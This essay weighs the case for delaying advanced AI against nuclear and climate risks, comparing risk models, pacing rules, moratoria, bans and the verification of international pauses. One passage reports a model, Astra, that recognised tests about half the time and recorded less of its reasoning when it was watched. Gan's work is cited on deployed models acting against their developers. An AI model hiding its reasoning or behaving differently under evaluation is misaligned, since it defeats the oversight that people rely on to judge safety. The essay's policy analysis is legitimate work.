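Companies may have an even weaker reason to wait. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Above a certain market size, the firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. The fact that real companies are racing is therefore poor evidence that speed is worth the risk, even for those racing.

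### A year of delay against a year of research

In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) makes a rougher comparison that is easier to check. For the state risks, he uses Ord's estimates for nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage, natural pandemics and natural disasters such as asteroid strikes. These estimates add up to about 0.3% a century, or 0.003% a year.

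McAleese's estimate of the benefit of delay is his own guess. He thought a superintelligence created in 2022 would have had about a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. He chose a number between Ord's 10%, which assumes serious work on safety, and the 90% or more he would expect without it. He then guessed that researchers would need about 50 years to bring the risk close to zero, or one percentage point a year. On these guesses, a year's delay would remove about 300 times as much risk as it added.

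Nobody can verify that a year of research would remove one percentage point of risk, but even if it removed only a hundredth as much, delay would still remove three times as much risk as it added. McAleese goes too far when he suggests that humanity could wait 1,000 years without accumulating significant state risk, since the total would be about 3%. But his argument only requires a delay of 50 years, which would add 0.15%.

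McAleese makes an exception for other dangerous technologies that people may invent soon. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 for man-made dangers that nobody has foreseen, and 1 in 50 for the remaining man-made risks. Together they come to about 8%, close to his 10% for AI. A safe superintelligence could help people handle these technologies if it arrived before them. If it arrived last, humanity would have to survive all of them without its help and then face the transition to superintelligence too.

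An 8% risk spread evenly over the century is a hazard of about 0.09% a year, and the threshold in Binder's model is still under 1%. But new technologies don't arrive at an even rate. If the whole 1 in 30 chance of an engineered pandemic fell within the next five years, the hazard would be almost 0.7% a year and the threshold about 6%. The best argument for haste is therefore the risk of engineered pandemics, and it depends on superintelligence arriving before the years when that risk is highest. The argument is weaker still if AI makes such pandemics easier to engineer.

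McAleese also warns that hurrying to get AI first leaves less time to make it safe, which could cancel the benefit. He prefers slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, which Bostrom calls differential technological development. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) similarly suggests that if AI is about to transform the world, directing scientific research towards safety instead of speed for several years could be quite valuable. Getting enough countries to agree on which technologies to slow would be difficult, though McAleese thinks delaying AI by a year might reduce the total risk even if the other technologies went ahead.

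### Speeding up everything or only AI

The 2PM article relies on *Existential Risk and Growth*, in which the economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) ask whether faster technological progress in general makes humanity safer. They separate risk that comes with time from risk that comes with progress.

When risk comes with time, the yearly danger depends on which technologies exist. Suppose people need a hundred years of progress at the present pace to reach safety, and the chance of a catastrophe along the way is 0.1% a year. The chance of a catastrophe before they reach safety is then about 9.5%. At twice the pace, they would get there in 50 years and the chance would be about 4.9%. If they stopped forever, a catastrophe would eventually be certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that going back to the technology of 1924 wouldn't help much, because humanity would have to live through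 the past century's nuclear standoffs again.

This argument works only if advanced technology eventually becomes safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an economic reason to expect it will. As people get richer, another television matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they will give up more consumption for safety. The yearly risk first rises with new technology and then falls as safety spending catches up. They call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar pattern economists have proposed for pollution.

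In one simulation, humanity faces a risk of 0.1% a year today and has about a 65% chance of long-term survival. Suddenly advancing technology by ten years raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, a small gain compared with most estimates of the risk from AI. If the jump carried a one-off risk of more than about 1.1%, it would lower the chance of survival overall.

By contrast, speed doesn't change the total risk from progress itself if each new technology is a dangerous experiment and the danger doesn't depend on how many experiments are running. Someone who will play ten rounds of Russian roulette faces the same total risk whether they play them in a day or over a year. Only stopping before the last round would reduce it. If running experiments side by side makes each of them more dangerous, going faster adds to the risk.

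In a revised version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimizes total risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high". They add, in a passage that 2PM quotes, that this rate can be finite when faster experimentation is disproportionately dangerous. 2PM treats the result as an argument against pausing, but an economy can keep growing while governments slow down one technology.

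The result also assumes that all technology speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner include a counterexample in which danger grows with technology while safety measures improve on a fixed schedule. There, speeding up technology alone reduces the chance of long-term survival to zero, because the danger grows faster than the safety measures improve. Faster AI could closely resemble this example if the institutions that control it take years to build no matter how quickly the models improve. A defender of speed can reply that AI would also accelerate other research, including safety research. That could make the acceleration more balanced, but only after AI was capable and reliable enough to do the research.

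In the basic model, if humanity has to go through a dangerous period anyway, a higher peak of danger is a stronger reason to go through it quickly. A commenter in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, an online discussion of the idea, suggested that speeding up probably stops being safer if the peak is high enough. That objection fails in the basic model but succeeds if waiting would lower the peak, as supporters of restraint believe it would for AI.

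Trammell and Aschenbrenner also assume that governments respond sensibly to danger. They cite other researchers who think the response falls far short of that, and they accept that a bad enough policy failure could reverse their result. They say they aren't arguing against regulating risky technologies, because in their model regulation is one of the main ways that wealth makes people safer. Limiting a few AI companies while leaving most other research alone would fit their advice to target precautions well.

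### Harms short of extinction

Ord's figures may understate how urgent nuclear weapons are, because they leave out wars that humanity would survive. Experts in the 2022 tournament gave an 8% chance to a nuclear war killing over a tenth of humanity by 2100. That is a risk of about 0.1% a year, 50 times the figure from Ord's estimates for nuclear war and climate change combined. Using this higher risk in Binder's model raises the threshold from 0.02% to about 1%.

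A threshold of 1% gives a stronger reason to proceed with AI, but it still favours waiting at the levels of risk that worry most researchers. It is also calculated as if a nuclear war that kills a tenth of humanity were as bad as a superintelligence that kills everybody. If a typical nuclear war would kill a fifth of humanity, and each death counts equally, the nuclear hazard should count for only a fifth as much, which lowers the threshold to about 0.2%. Including future generations would lower it further.

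A nuclear war that people survived could also change the transition to advanced AI. The survivors might go decades without the factories needed to build it, or they might build it carelessly because they needed help. McAleese points out that even worsening relations between major powers could make it harder to agree to limit AI. He thinks climate change could have a similar effect, since people suffering from severe warming might try any technology that seemed likely to help. These risks give governments a reason to prevent wars and cut emissions now, but they don't clearly favour building AI sooner.

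Unlike a constant yearly hazard, climate change does much of its harm gradually and with near certainty, and the amount depends on how much carbon people emit in the meantime. If superintelligence arrived in 2050 instead of 2040, the world might therefore be hotter, with more damage to repair. This is a drawback of delay, but governments could avoid much of that damage with existing technologies such as solar panels, and a limit on more capable AI wouldn't prevent their use.

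### What a superintelligence would remove

In Binder's model, a successful launch ends every other danger. McAleese assumes much the same, arguing that a superintelligence aligned with human aims would be powerful enough to remove all further risks. But power to remove a risk isn't enough if the people in charge don't want it removed. Nuclear weapons exist because nine governments want them, and a superintelligence that followed one government's instructions might help it build better ones. Even a system that pursued peace would have to persuade the other eight to disarm or try to force them, which could start a nuclear war.

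It is easy to include this doubt in the model. If a successful launch would remove only a fraction f of the background hazard, then each year of delay adds only that fraction to the danger, and the threshold becomes

r = fh / (fh + d).

With h at 0.1% and d at 0.1, a superintelligence that removed half the hazard would lower the threshold from 1% to about 0.5%. If it removed none of the hazard, the threshold would be zero, and existing risks would give no reason to launch. If it made nuclear war more likely, those risks would be a reason to hold back.

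Governments can also reduce the background hazard without AI. If new arms control treaties halved it from 0.1% to 0.05% a year, the threshold would again fall to about 0.5%, and humanity could reasonably wait about seven years longer. McAleese likewise argues that reducing other existential risks might let humanity delay superintelligence safely if researchers needed more time. Someone who cites nuclear danger as a reason to hurry AI should therefore also support arms control, which is useful whether or not hurrying is justified.

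Building superintelligence quickly is also a poor precaution against nuclear war. If the damage condition is extinction, the precautionary argument for it fails Steel's consistency test, because a hurried superintelligence meets that condition at least as clearly as nuclear war does. Treaties and better warning systems carry no comparable danger.

### Whether delay makes AI safer

Everything so far assumes that the transition risk falls during the delay. The next table shows how the threshold changes if the risk falls more slowly.

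| Yearly fall in transition risk | Threshold at a hazard of 0.002% | Threshold at a hazard of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 0.02% | 1% |
| About 1% | 0.2% | 9% |
| About 0.1% | 2% | 50% |
| None | Launch at any risk | Launch at any risk |

If Ord's estimates of the risks from nuclear war and climate change are right, waiting is justified even if safety research makes very slow progress. There is a serious case for hurrying only if the research achieves almost nothing or those risks are much higher than he estimates.

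Nobody knows how fast the research will go. McAleese expects early progress to be easier than later progress, since researchers solve the simplest problems first. But more people are joining the field, and their work should become more relevant as the systems they study come to resemble the first superintelligence. He guesses that these effects roughly cancel out and produce steady progress, but he has no data to support this.

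Delay can also create new dangers. If computing power keeps getting cheaper while leading companies wait, more groups will be able to afford to build a superintelligence. McAleese calls this a "hardware overhang" and expects it to make a race worse, partly because poorer groups may have no safety staff. In the model, the transition risk could then start rising again, and waiting any longer would be a mistake. Slowing both hardware and AI progress would reduce this problem, though chip makers have strong reasons to resist.

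Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, shows that AI itself can be a state risk. A model in use can act against its developers' intentions, and it has more opportunities to do so the longer it runs. Training a stronger model adds a transition risk. If developers make the same progress more slowly, they face the same transition risk but spend more months running the models they already have. Gan proves that slowing down therefore makes a catastrophe more likely if safety research achieves nothing.

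Gan's results change a lot if the research works. One scenario uses numbers from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. In that scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 75% at full speed. Gan compares this with a plan in which a company uses all its computing power for safety research for a year. The company then follows its original development path, and its growing computing power lets it keep doing much more safety research than before. Even if research is only just productive enough for the plan to stay within its risk limit, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8%.

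The 75% figure is a judgement, and Gan stresses that nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. His comparison still shows why it matters what people do during a pause. A law that stopped safety research along with everything else would prolong our exposure to nuclear weapons and existing AI models and gain very little. A pause of the same length could be worthwhile if companies had to use it for safety research and somebody checked whether the research was making the models safer.

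### Adding a risk to a world that already has several

The way probabilities combine doesn't imply that a world already facing nuclear weapons and climate change should reject AI, though it's natural to think that a world with two grave dangers shouldn't add a third.

If the risks are independent, humanity's chance of surviving all of them is

(1 − nuclear risk) × (1 − climate risk) × (1 − AI risk).

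With Ord's estimates, the chance of surviving all three risks is 0.999 × 0.999 × 0.9, or about 89.8%. Removing the AI risk would raise it to 99.8%, a gain of 9.98 percentage points. Without the nuclear and climate risks, the gain would be 10 points. The other two risks therefore make avoiding the AI risk very slightly less valuable, because humanity might not survive to benefit. The effect is larger when the other risks are larger.

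| Extinction risk from everything else | Gain from removing a 10% AI risk |
|---|---|
| None | 10 points |
| 0.2% | 9.98 points |
| 50% | 5 points |
| 90% | 1 point |

According to Harris's *Summary*, the philosopher David Thorstad reached a related conclusion, that the case for spending money to reduce existential risk is stronger when the overall risk is lower. Protecting a future from one danger achieves less if another will probably destroy it anyway.

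The calculation changes if the risks affect one another. If they are independent, the tournament experts' estimates of 12% for an AI catastrophe and 8% for a nuclear one give a 0.88 × 0.92, or about 81%, chance of avoiding both. Removing the AI risk raises that chance to 92%, a gain of 11 points. If restraint on AI also lowered the nuclear risk from 8% to 7%, the gain would be 12 points. The extra point depends on AI affecting the risk of nuclear war, not just on nuclear weapons existing.

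Existing dangers would matter much more if there were a limit on the total risk. Suppose people decided that the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 must not exceed 15%. Without nuclear weapons, they could accept an AI with a 12% risk. With an 8% nuclear risk, they could accept an AI risk of only about 7.6%, so the same AI would exceed the limit. This limit is like the risk budget for a series of model releases, except that it covers every source of catastrophe.

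Such a budget needs a separate defence, because ordinary expected value contains no fixed limit. A defender could say that people have a right not to face more than a certain level of danger in their lifetimes, whatever its source. That is reasonable, but it has odd results. If the limit were 5%, the nuclear risk alone would already exceed it, and every other activity with any chance of catastrophe, however small, would break the rule. A country without nuclear weapons might also have to give up the benefits of AI because other countries' nuclear weapons had used up the budget.

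A limit on total risk can even favour haste. For example, an AI system might have a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe but otherwise reduce the nuclear risk from 8% to 2%. Building it would lower the total risk from 8% to just under 5%. Under a 5% limit, people would have to build the system unless they could reduce the nuclear risk in some other way. A limit on total risk therefore supports restraint only if AI adds more danger than it removes, which is already in dispute.

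The AI Futures Project has proposed a simpler limit that applies only to AI. According to Gan, each leading company could incur an existential risk of no more than 1% a month, as judged by independent assessors. A company that incurred the full 1% every month would run a risk of about 11% over a year. The tournament's experts gave a lower probability of a nuclear catastrophe over the rest of the century, so including nuclear risk in the same budget would hardly change how strict it needed to be.

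A better reason to avoid adding risks is that people have a limited capacity to deal with them. The same presidents and diplomats would have to respond to a nuclear crisis and an AI crisis, possibly in the same week. Suppose, for illustration, that a nuclear crisis occurs in 10% of years, and that leaders who can concentrate on it have a 1% chance of failing to prevent a catastrophe. The yearly risk of catastrophe is then 0.1%. Adding equally common and equally dangerous AI crises doubles the risk to 0.2% if leaders can handle the two separately. But if the chance of failure rises to 20% in a year with both crises, the total is about 0.38%, nearly four times the original risk.

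No one has measured how large this effect would be. Governments can hire more experts, and an emergency line between two capitals could serve in both kinds of crisis. But McAleese's point about international relations gives the argument some support, because an agreement on AI depends on the same governments that are failing to renew their nuclear treaties. If capacity is the problem, the sensible response is to spread the dangers out over time and prepare for them. A government might reasonably accept a new AI system in a calm decade but refuse to let companies launch it during a nuclear standoff.

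## Which forms of restraint precaution supports

A government that wants to spread dangers out over time could order a two-week wait between AI models or join a worldwide ban, but these measures differ in how well they meet the proportionality tests. A precaution must not create a threat that the same rule would forbid (consistency), and it should be the least burdensome one that protects people enough (efficiency). The table lists the main proposals from mildest to strictest.

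| Restraint | What stops | What would let development continue | Who must prove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety threshold | A model that reaches a dangerous level of capability | Evidence that its safeguards are adequate | The developer |
| Pacing by waiting period | The use of a new model to build its successor | The end of the period | Nobody |
| Pacing by risk ceiling | Progress that would push the monthly risk above a limit | An estimate that the risk is below the limit | Independent assessors |
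| Conditional moratorium | All development of superintelligence | Broad scientific agreement that it is safe, and public support | Those who want to build it |
| Lasting ban | All development of superintelligence | A decision to repeal the ban | Not specified |

### Thresholds that trigger safeguards

AI companies already apply thresholds to themselves. OpenAI classifies its models by how much harm they could help people do, and a higher class requires stronger safeguards. In February 2026, it classed its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" risk in cybersecurity as a precaution, according to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*. The low standard of evidence makes sense because the remedy is mild. If the classification was wrong, OpenAI lost some money and convenience.

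Extra safeguards don't threaten anyone with catastrophe, so thresholds pass the consistency test, but they may not protect people enough. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, a podcast episode from December, describes how OpenAI handled its model Astra. After finding that Astra was extremely good at hacking, the company paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more tests. But Astra detected about half the time that it was being tested, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. A rule that put the burden of proof on the developer would have prevented the release.

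In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Joe Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic but writes for himself, lists three things that safe development depends on: progress in safety research, the ability to evaluate risk, and the ability to hold capabilities back when safety requires it. Thresholds depend heavily on evaluating risk, so they protect people least when models can tell they are being tested.

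Competition also weakens thresholds that companies set for themselves. Since 2025, OpenAI's rules have allowed it to relax its safety requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar protection. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate but removed the pledge in February 2026, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. There is a reasonable argument for this, since a careful company that stops alone may leave development to careless ones. But then the public can't rely on such promises in a close race, when they matter most.

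Anthropic's chief executive now wants the law to do what the pledge did. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes a system of checkpoints. A model that reaches a set level of capability may not advance until its developer shows that it has specific safety properties. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project agrees that governments should be able to block dangerous models. He expects many disputed judgement calls because the science of risk assessment is immature, but thinks this is still better than trusting companies to judge their own work.

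### Pacing

Amodei thinks earlier calls for a slowdown, such as a 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause, made little sense because researchers couldn't have used the time well. In his September essay, he compares studying the safety of that period's models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study those behaviours directly. He believes "even an extra year or two" of such work could greatly reduce the danger.

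More than 1,300 employees of American AI companies had already raised the idea in an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development. Fist and Khan point out in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that the signatories were asking only for the *option* to slow down. Someone who doubts that AI is dangerous could therefore sign the letter.

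On 30 November, Amodei went further and proposed legislation that includes a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve later ones. The waiting period is meant to keep AI systems from building their successors faster than people can check them. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, alongside its training delay of at least six weeks. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to safety and related work, that more than 100 other employees are following, and that smaller-scale research continues. Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could exceed human abilities.

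These measures would delay AI progress much less than their names suggest. Lifland and his colleagues modelled a 60 to 90 day waiting period that starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. It would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if it lasted throughout this period, would delay these milestones by about two and four weeks respectively. The six-week training delay would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this effect. All these figures are medians from very uncertain forecasts.

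Pacing therefore passes the efficiency test only if a little extra time would greatly reduce the risk. Amodei expects that it would. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which would be too long for the United States without an agreement with China. They disagree mainly about how quickly safety research reduces the danger.

### A ceiling on risk and a limit on delay

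In his model of pacing, Gan examines what a government can promise when it doesn't know how productive safety research is. The government promises that the monthly chance of catastrophe will stay below roughly 1%, and that no advance in capability will arrive more than 12 months late. The 12-month limit represents the country's lead over a foreign rival, which would overtake it if the delay were longer.

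The model covers the period from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all intellectual work. At full speed, this transition takes 18 months, with a 75% chance that people irreversibly lose control. The company uses half its computing power to make AI models more capable, 5% for safety, and the rest to serve customers. Its total computing power doubles every six months.

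Without new safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so research has to halve the danger 5.8 times. If the company used all its computing power for safety, each halving would take about 2.9 months, and the total would be about 17 months. Development can last at most 30 months, the original 18 plus the permitted 12. Seventeen months is 57% of 30, so if safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy can both meet the ceiling and finish in time.

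Gan's solution, which begins with a year of only safety research, requires research to be at most 21% more productive than this minimum. By the end of that year the company's computing power has quadrupled, so it can repeat its original development path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half and put the rest into safety. If research is just productive enough for this, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%.

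Under the plan, customers would lose 13% of the value of the services they would otherwise receive over five years. They would lose all of the value in the first two years, and the five-year loss is small only because later services are worth so much more. It is hard to see how a company could pay for its data centres while selling nothing for two years. If safety research is as productive as the scenario assumes, a version with seven and a half months of safety work would reduce the loss to 4.1%.

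The 75% risk, the 18 months and the estimate of how well safety research works come from judgements by the AI Futures Project, and Gan assumes other inputs himself, so the 8% is not a forecast. The 8% is as large as the risk of nuclear catastrophe that experts estimated in the 2022 tournament.

The model is more useful for comparing types of rule. If the government sets how a company divides its computing power, it knows roughly when each advance will arrive but not how dangerous that advance will be. If it sets the level of risk instead, it doesn't know how long development will take. A risk ceiling fits the precautionary principle better, but inspectors can check how a company uses its chips much more easily than they can measure a 1% chance of losing control of an AI. Lifland prefers limits on the computing power used for AI research, at least for now.

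### A conditional moratorium

In October 2025, tens of thousands of people, including many researchers, signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. In February 2026 Philip Hunt, a Labour politician and former minister, took up the call in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*. Hunt wants Britain to lead negotiations for an international agreement because the country set early standards for in vitro fertilisation and has experience of arms treaties. He would apply targeted rules to the most powerful models and let beneficial uses of AI flourish.

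The moratorium fully reverses the burden of proof. John McGinnis argued that governments should wait for consensus before regulating existential risk from AI, while the signers want developers to wait for consensus before building superintelligence. Experts disagree widely about the chance of losing control, so whichever side had to show consensus would lose. If they go on disagreeing, the moratorium becomes permanent without anyone having decided that it should. Its supporters could reduce this problem by naming a body to judge the evidence and describing the tests a safe system would have to pass.

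Requiring public support partly addresses Olle Häggström's complaint that AI companies gamble with people who never agreed to it. Public support would also be easier to measure than scientific consensus, although the statement doesn't specify which countries' populations count.

A moratorium on superintelligence would leave existing systems in use. 80,000 Hours notes that if companies built nothing more powerful, people could keep using today's chatbots and businesses could keep finding new uses for them. Semafor's *View* (2026) argues that current capabilities are enough for years of innovation and growth. A moratorium would still be more burdensome than pacing, because people would have to wait longer for anything that only a more capable system could do. Under the efficiency test, the moratorium's supporters have to show that milder measures would not protect people enough.

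Under the AI Futures Project's proposed Plan A, the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035 when AI reached the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group thinks people can't prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready. Semafor's columnist said the plan reads "a bit like a fairy tale", with leaders suddenly setting politics and greed aside. The plan may also start too late. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, expects superintelligence perhaps around early 2028 if nobody slows down, a year before the planned agreement. Lifland now wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and to resume slowly if China refuses a deal.

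No government has adopted a moratorium. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* (November 2026) reports that the American and Chinese governments have both so far refused to slow AI through regulation. Jurkovic thinks it would take an incident about ten times as severe as the attack on Hugging Face for Congress or the president to act within six months, and considers California a more promising place for a law.

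### A lasting ban

In September 2026 Miotti urged governments to prohibit superintelligence without waiting for "another warning shot". Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a bill to restrict hardware instead. According to Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*, which opposes the idea, the bill would ban building more AI computing power in the United States, as well as related exports. Restricting computing power would also limit how many people could use existing models, so the bill would lose benefits that a ban on superintelligence would preserve.

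Whether a ban passes the consistency test depends heavily on how governments enforce it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn of extinction by AI, argued in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023) that countries should be willing to destroy an illegal data centre by airstrike. He also argued that they should put preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange, and accept some risk of one to stop large training runs.

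If the damage condition is extinction, a precautionary rule may consistently forbid superintelligence while allowing threats against nuclear-armed states over data centres, because a nuclear war would probably leave survivors. If the damage condition is the death of hundreds of millions of people, the rule forbids those threats too. A defender could reply that the threat would rarely have to be carried out, as with nuclear deterrence. But before bombing a data centre, a government would need much better evidence of what was happening inside it than anyone now has. Trade penalties and chip controls are far less dangerous, so they better suit anyone who wants a ban on precautionary grounds.

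In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer the objection that a ban would deny cures to sick people. They recommend that people who hope superintelligence will save them sign up for brain preservation, which they think offers better odds than a rogue superintelligence. They also say that, as far as they know, nobody has asked the sick and dying whether they want their families put in danger for such a cure. The point about consent is good, but the advice on brain preservation will comfort few people, because nobody has ever revived a preserved brain.

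A lasting ban would therefore be proportionate only if no slower or more limited kind of development could ever be safe enough. The evidence so far doesn't show that, and the case for a ban that governments review regularly is much stronger.

### How restraint can backfire

A country that slows down alone may lose its lead to a less careful rival, and the world would face the same danger from different people. How soon this happens depends on how much the rival learns from the leader. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind without American companies to follow. Slower American progress would give them less to copy. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on American companies' computing power or methods would reduce the US lead but probably not eliminate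 it.

A lead can also last longer than its size in months suggests. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan models a rival that is six months behind and gets about 81% of its initial progress from the leader's discoveries. If the leader stops completely, the rival needs 12 months to catch up. Gan took the 12 months from the AI Futures Project and derived the 81% from that figure, so the model is not independent evidence for ChinaTalk's conclusion.

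In the same paper, Gan finds that if a foreign rival keeps racing, a monthly risk ceiling lowers the leading country's own chance of causing a catastrophe but raises the world's overall risk. A rule that companies may use only older models for AI research, which resembles Amodei's waiting period, has the same effect. Both rules slow the leader mainly towards the end, when models are most capable, which lets the rival catch up. Gan assumes that the rival's safety research is half as productive as the leader's. Under those conditions, a risk ceiling in one country fails the consistency test, because it adds to the danger it is meant to reduce. Requiring companies to reserve minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research spreads the delay more evenly over the period.

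Even a comfortable lead over China may not persuade US politicians to slow AI development. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* (2026), asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. If politicians always want a larger lead, the United States will never use its lead for safety. A law could avoid this by setting in advance the lead at which development must slow.

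Companies face the same problem on a smaller scale. The blogger Scott Alexander supports a global pause but objects to demanding that careful companies and their staff stop regardless of what others do. According to thezvi, in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander fears that this would leave the world worse prepared if the race continued. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, replies that a company could pause conditionally, moving its staff to safety research and products and resuming training if nobody followed. He admits that one difficulty would be deciding from ambiguous evidence whether others were following.

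Waiting to pause until models are very powerful creates a risk of theft. In an interview summarised in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026), Christiano warns that if a company built such a system and then held it back, someone might steal it or the methods behind it. He wants companies to pause work on better algorithms now, until their security and control over the models have caught up.

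A pause can also go wrong if unused computing power accumulates and then speeds up the progress that the pause was meant to slow. If chip factories keep working during a one-year pause, a company in Gan's model ends it with four times the computing power. In that model, quadrupling the computing power for research doubles its speed, so a company that went back to its old practices would at first move twice as fast as before. A pause with no rules for how it ends would therefore be much riskier. Governments could prevent the speedup by keeping a speed limit in force after the pause, and Gan's plan uses the additional chips for safety research.

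The loss of investment is harder to reverse. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that AI progress depends on cheaper computing and enormous investment, and that investment depends on momentum. If a pause frightened investors away, restarting would be difficult, so a pause would probably mean an "AI winter", a long period with little money or interest. The author considers a future without superintelligence worse than even a moderate existential risk.

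The fear about investors is reasonable. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November, and people who invested for fast growth may not stay through a ten-year pause. But companies could still earn money from existing models, and interest in AI recovered after the AI winters of the 1970s and late 1980s. wolajacy also argues that cheaper computing would keep pushing AI forward, so losing investment would probably delay superintelligence rather than prevent it. Toby Ord's estimates imply a background hazard low enough for humanity to accept a long delay. Losing investment would do more harm if it also ended safety research, much of which AI companies pay for.

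### How long an agreement could last

An agreement between the leading countries would remove much of the danger from rivals if each could detect cheating in time to respond. Gan shows that this gets harder during a pause because computing power keeps growing, so a country that secretly resumed development could catch up with the most advanced existing systems sooner. In his example, the time a rival needs to catch up falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 5.7 months after two years. Once it drops below about 6.9 months, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the countries gain from cooperating.

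| Conditions | How long the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| Gan's basic example | 18.9 months |
| Both countries also do verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It can't hold at all |

All of these pauses are much shorter than the five-year pause in Plan A. The exact number of months depends on the costs and benefits assumed for each country, but the mechanism seems sound. A long pause needs cheap monitoring, limits on computing power, or both.

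More than two dozen researchers proposed such limits in October 2026. Under their "hardwired pause", manufacturers would switch from making chips that can train new models to making chips that can only run existing ones, and governments would phase out the old chips. Since computing power for training would no longer grow, the plan addresses both the shrinking time to respond and the rush at the end of a pause. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, members of the group argue that the pause could last a decade or more. A single Dutch company makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, and anyone cheating would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years to go significantly beyond today's best models. Better training methods would gradually reduce the number of chips needed.

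A hardwired pause would also be slow to undo. If safety research succeeded after three years, factories would have to start making training chips again, and people would wait longer for AI's benefits. The group suggests internationally governed reserves where scientists could keep using training chips. These would help, but somebody would have to guard them closely.

Jeremie and Edouard Harris, whose company Gladstone AI advises the US government on AI risk, don't expect a formal treaty, because the Senate would have to ratify it. They told Shapira, in *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* (2026), that they expect the two presidents to negotiate directly after an AI disaster that kills many people. They also warn that nobody yet has the technology to reliably confirm that China has paused.

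Building that technology now would not require any company to slow down. Fist and Khan favour such "low-regret" preparations, meaning steps that do little harm if the danger turns out to be exaggerated. Better ways to count chips and inspect data centres would cost very little compared with a pause, and would not cause a catastrophe themselves. Without them, two presidents could agree to a pause within a week of a disaster, but neither could tell whether the other was keeping it.

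## Whether AI draws attention away from nuclear and climate risks

Even cheap preparations, such as better ways to count chips, need officials and money. If those would otherwise have gone to arms control or climate policy, a campaign for restraint on AI might do more harm than good. If it did, premise 5 of the argument for restraint would be false.

People who fear that AI draws attention away from nuclear and climate risks use "attention" to mean several things: public worry, media coverage, money and skilled people, and politicians' time. These are limited in different ways. A donor can spend a dollar only once, and a newspaper has only one front page. A summit can cover two subjects, but each gets less time. Public worry may have no fixed limit. Evidence that AI leaves public worry about the climate unchanged therefore shows little about how funders allocate grants.

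### How AI might dilute concern

Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024), in *AI and the falling sky*, argue that people give too much weight to extinction by AI because it makes good headlines. They are mostly concerned about harms AI already causes, such as biased medical advice. But they also complain that discussions of existential risk from AI seldom mention nuclear weapons, climate change or drug-resistant infections. They assume that these dangers are at least as likely as AI to become existential, and conclude that the response to AI should be proportionate to the response to these dangers. In their view, it seems inconsistent to halt AI development while doing little about nuclear weapons or the climate.

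The 2023 extinction statement mentions nuclear war but not climate change, so the complaint about silence fits climate change better. The assumption about likelihood is hard to reconcile with estimates from Toby Ord and the 2022 forecasting tournament, which put the probability of extinction much higher for AI than for nuclear war. The inconsistency is also no reason to do less about AI, since a government could resolve it by doing more about nuclear weapons.

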